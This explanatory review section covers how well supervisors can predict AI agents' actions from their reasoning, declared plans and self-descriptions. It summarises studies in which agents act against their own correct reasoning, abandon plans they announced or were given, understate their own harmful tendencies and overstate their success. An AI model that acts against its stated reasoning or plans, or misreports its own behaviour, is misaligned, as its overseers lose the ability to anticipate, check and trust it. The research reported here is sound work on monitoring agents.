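Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested phone-operating agents on three sets of recorded tasks. They used a model to work out which action the agent's written reasoning implied, then checked both that action and the one the agent took against the correct answer. In 14 of 18 combinations of agent and task set, the reasoning was right more often than the action. Larger agents did better, but even the largest, with 72 billion parameters, took a wrong action after reasoning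 correctly in more than 10 per cent of steps. At that rate, someone relying on the reasoning to predict the agent's actions would be surprised at least twice, on average, in a 20-step task.

The real rate of mismatch could be higher, because this count leaves out steps where the reasoning and the action were both wrong but didn't match each other. It could also be lower, because the model that interpreted the reasoning sometimes made mistakes. Either way, a display that shows the command itself avoids this mismatch.

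The effect of the action is harder to show. A user can't tell from a highlighted "Confirm" button whether pressing it will save a draft or pay a bill. Researchers are training world models to predict what the screen will show next, and *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) compares four forms the prediction can take. Two are text descriptions, one of the whole next screen and the other of only what will change. For a payment, the shorter description might be "The basket will be empty and a receipt will appear."

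According to *MobileDreamer* (2026), text predictions lose the position of things on the screen, while predicted screenshots take a lot of computing and render fine detail poorly. That matters on a payment screen, where the fine detail includes the amount and the recipient's name. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) predicts the consequences in the network's internal numbers. This was much faster than predicting screens and gave better results, but a person can't read the prediction. All three papers are mainly about helping the agent choose its actions, and a prediction that is good for that may not make sense to a user.

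Some actions also have effects that no screen shows. An agent that calls another program may change a database it can't observe. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, suggests that such an agent could use a world model to predict the likely outcome before it makes the call. A display could show that prediction, labelled as a forecast.

### How often agents keep to an announced plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan for each task and then carry it out one action at a time, with the plan in view. A program checked whether every step it could score happened in the announced order. Extra actions between those steps did not count against the model. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

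| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a simulation (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12 per cent on software bugs.

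Agents followed longer plans much less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek kept to 39 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 10 per cent of those with eight to ten. The figures would be similar, about 37 and 13 per cent, if every step had an 80 per cent chance of happening in its place, independently of the others, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents lose track of long plans. An agent can be right about its next step four times in five and still rarely complete a long plan as announced. A display of the next step or two would therefore deserve more trust than a display of the whole plan.

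These rates are rough. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well. An agent can also have a good reason to leave its plan. If it finds the mug in the first cupboard, it doesn't need to open the second, but a strict check would probably count the skipped step as a broken plan.

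Oota and colleagues also tried software that feeds the model its own steps in the announced order. With plans divided into sub-goals, DeepSeek's success on the household chores rose from 48 to 84 per cent. The software guaranteed the order of the steps, but only 37 per cent of these plans reached their last step within the limit on actions. Many of the tasks must therefore have succeeded before the list was finished, and a supervisor would have seen steps announced that were never carried out.

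Agents also depart from plans that people give them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of which had instructions to work through set phases, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. With the standard plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction, while Devstral-small kept the order but added extra work. The researchers suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. Similarly, a display might work better if it asked the agent for a new plan every few steps instead of leaving the first one on the screen.

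### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, which tested for things like lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested twelve entries, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and compared each model's predictions with how often it behaved that way in different situations. They scored the match as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

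| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. A supervisor who wants to know how an agent will probably behave would do better to look at records of what similar agents have done than to ask the agent.

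Training a model on records of its own behaviour helps it predict that behaviour, though apparently not because it has inside knowledge of itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how they would answer if a prompt were different. Both improved, but each judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar found that the training also changes the behaviour the model is learning to predict.

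Agents also overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its work put its chance of having succeeded at 77 per cent, when the real rate was 22 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that several became more so as they worked through a long task. Most were still better than chance at judging which tasks they were more likely to complete. A display could therefore use such estimates to rank jobs by risk, but it should not show the percentages themselves.

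A model's explanations of particular answers seem to be more informative than its general descriptions of itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour on related questions, and helped more than an explanation written by a different model, even a stronger one. This conflicts with the finding that models have no inside knowledge. The results may differ because explaining one answer can reveal what information the model used to reach it, while a question about its general habits tends to produce a generic reply.

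People benefit from these explanations too. In the human study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would answer altered versions of a question. Explanations made them more accurate, more confident and less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. The size of the benefit depended on the type of alteration. The study did not test whether explanations help people predict an agent's next action.
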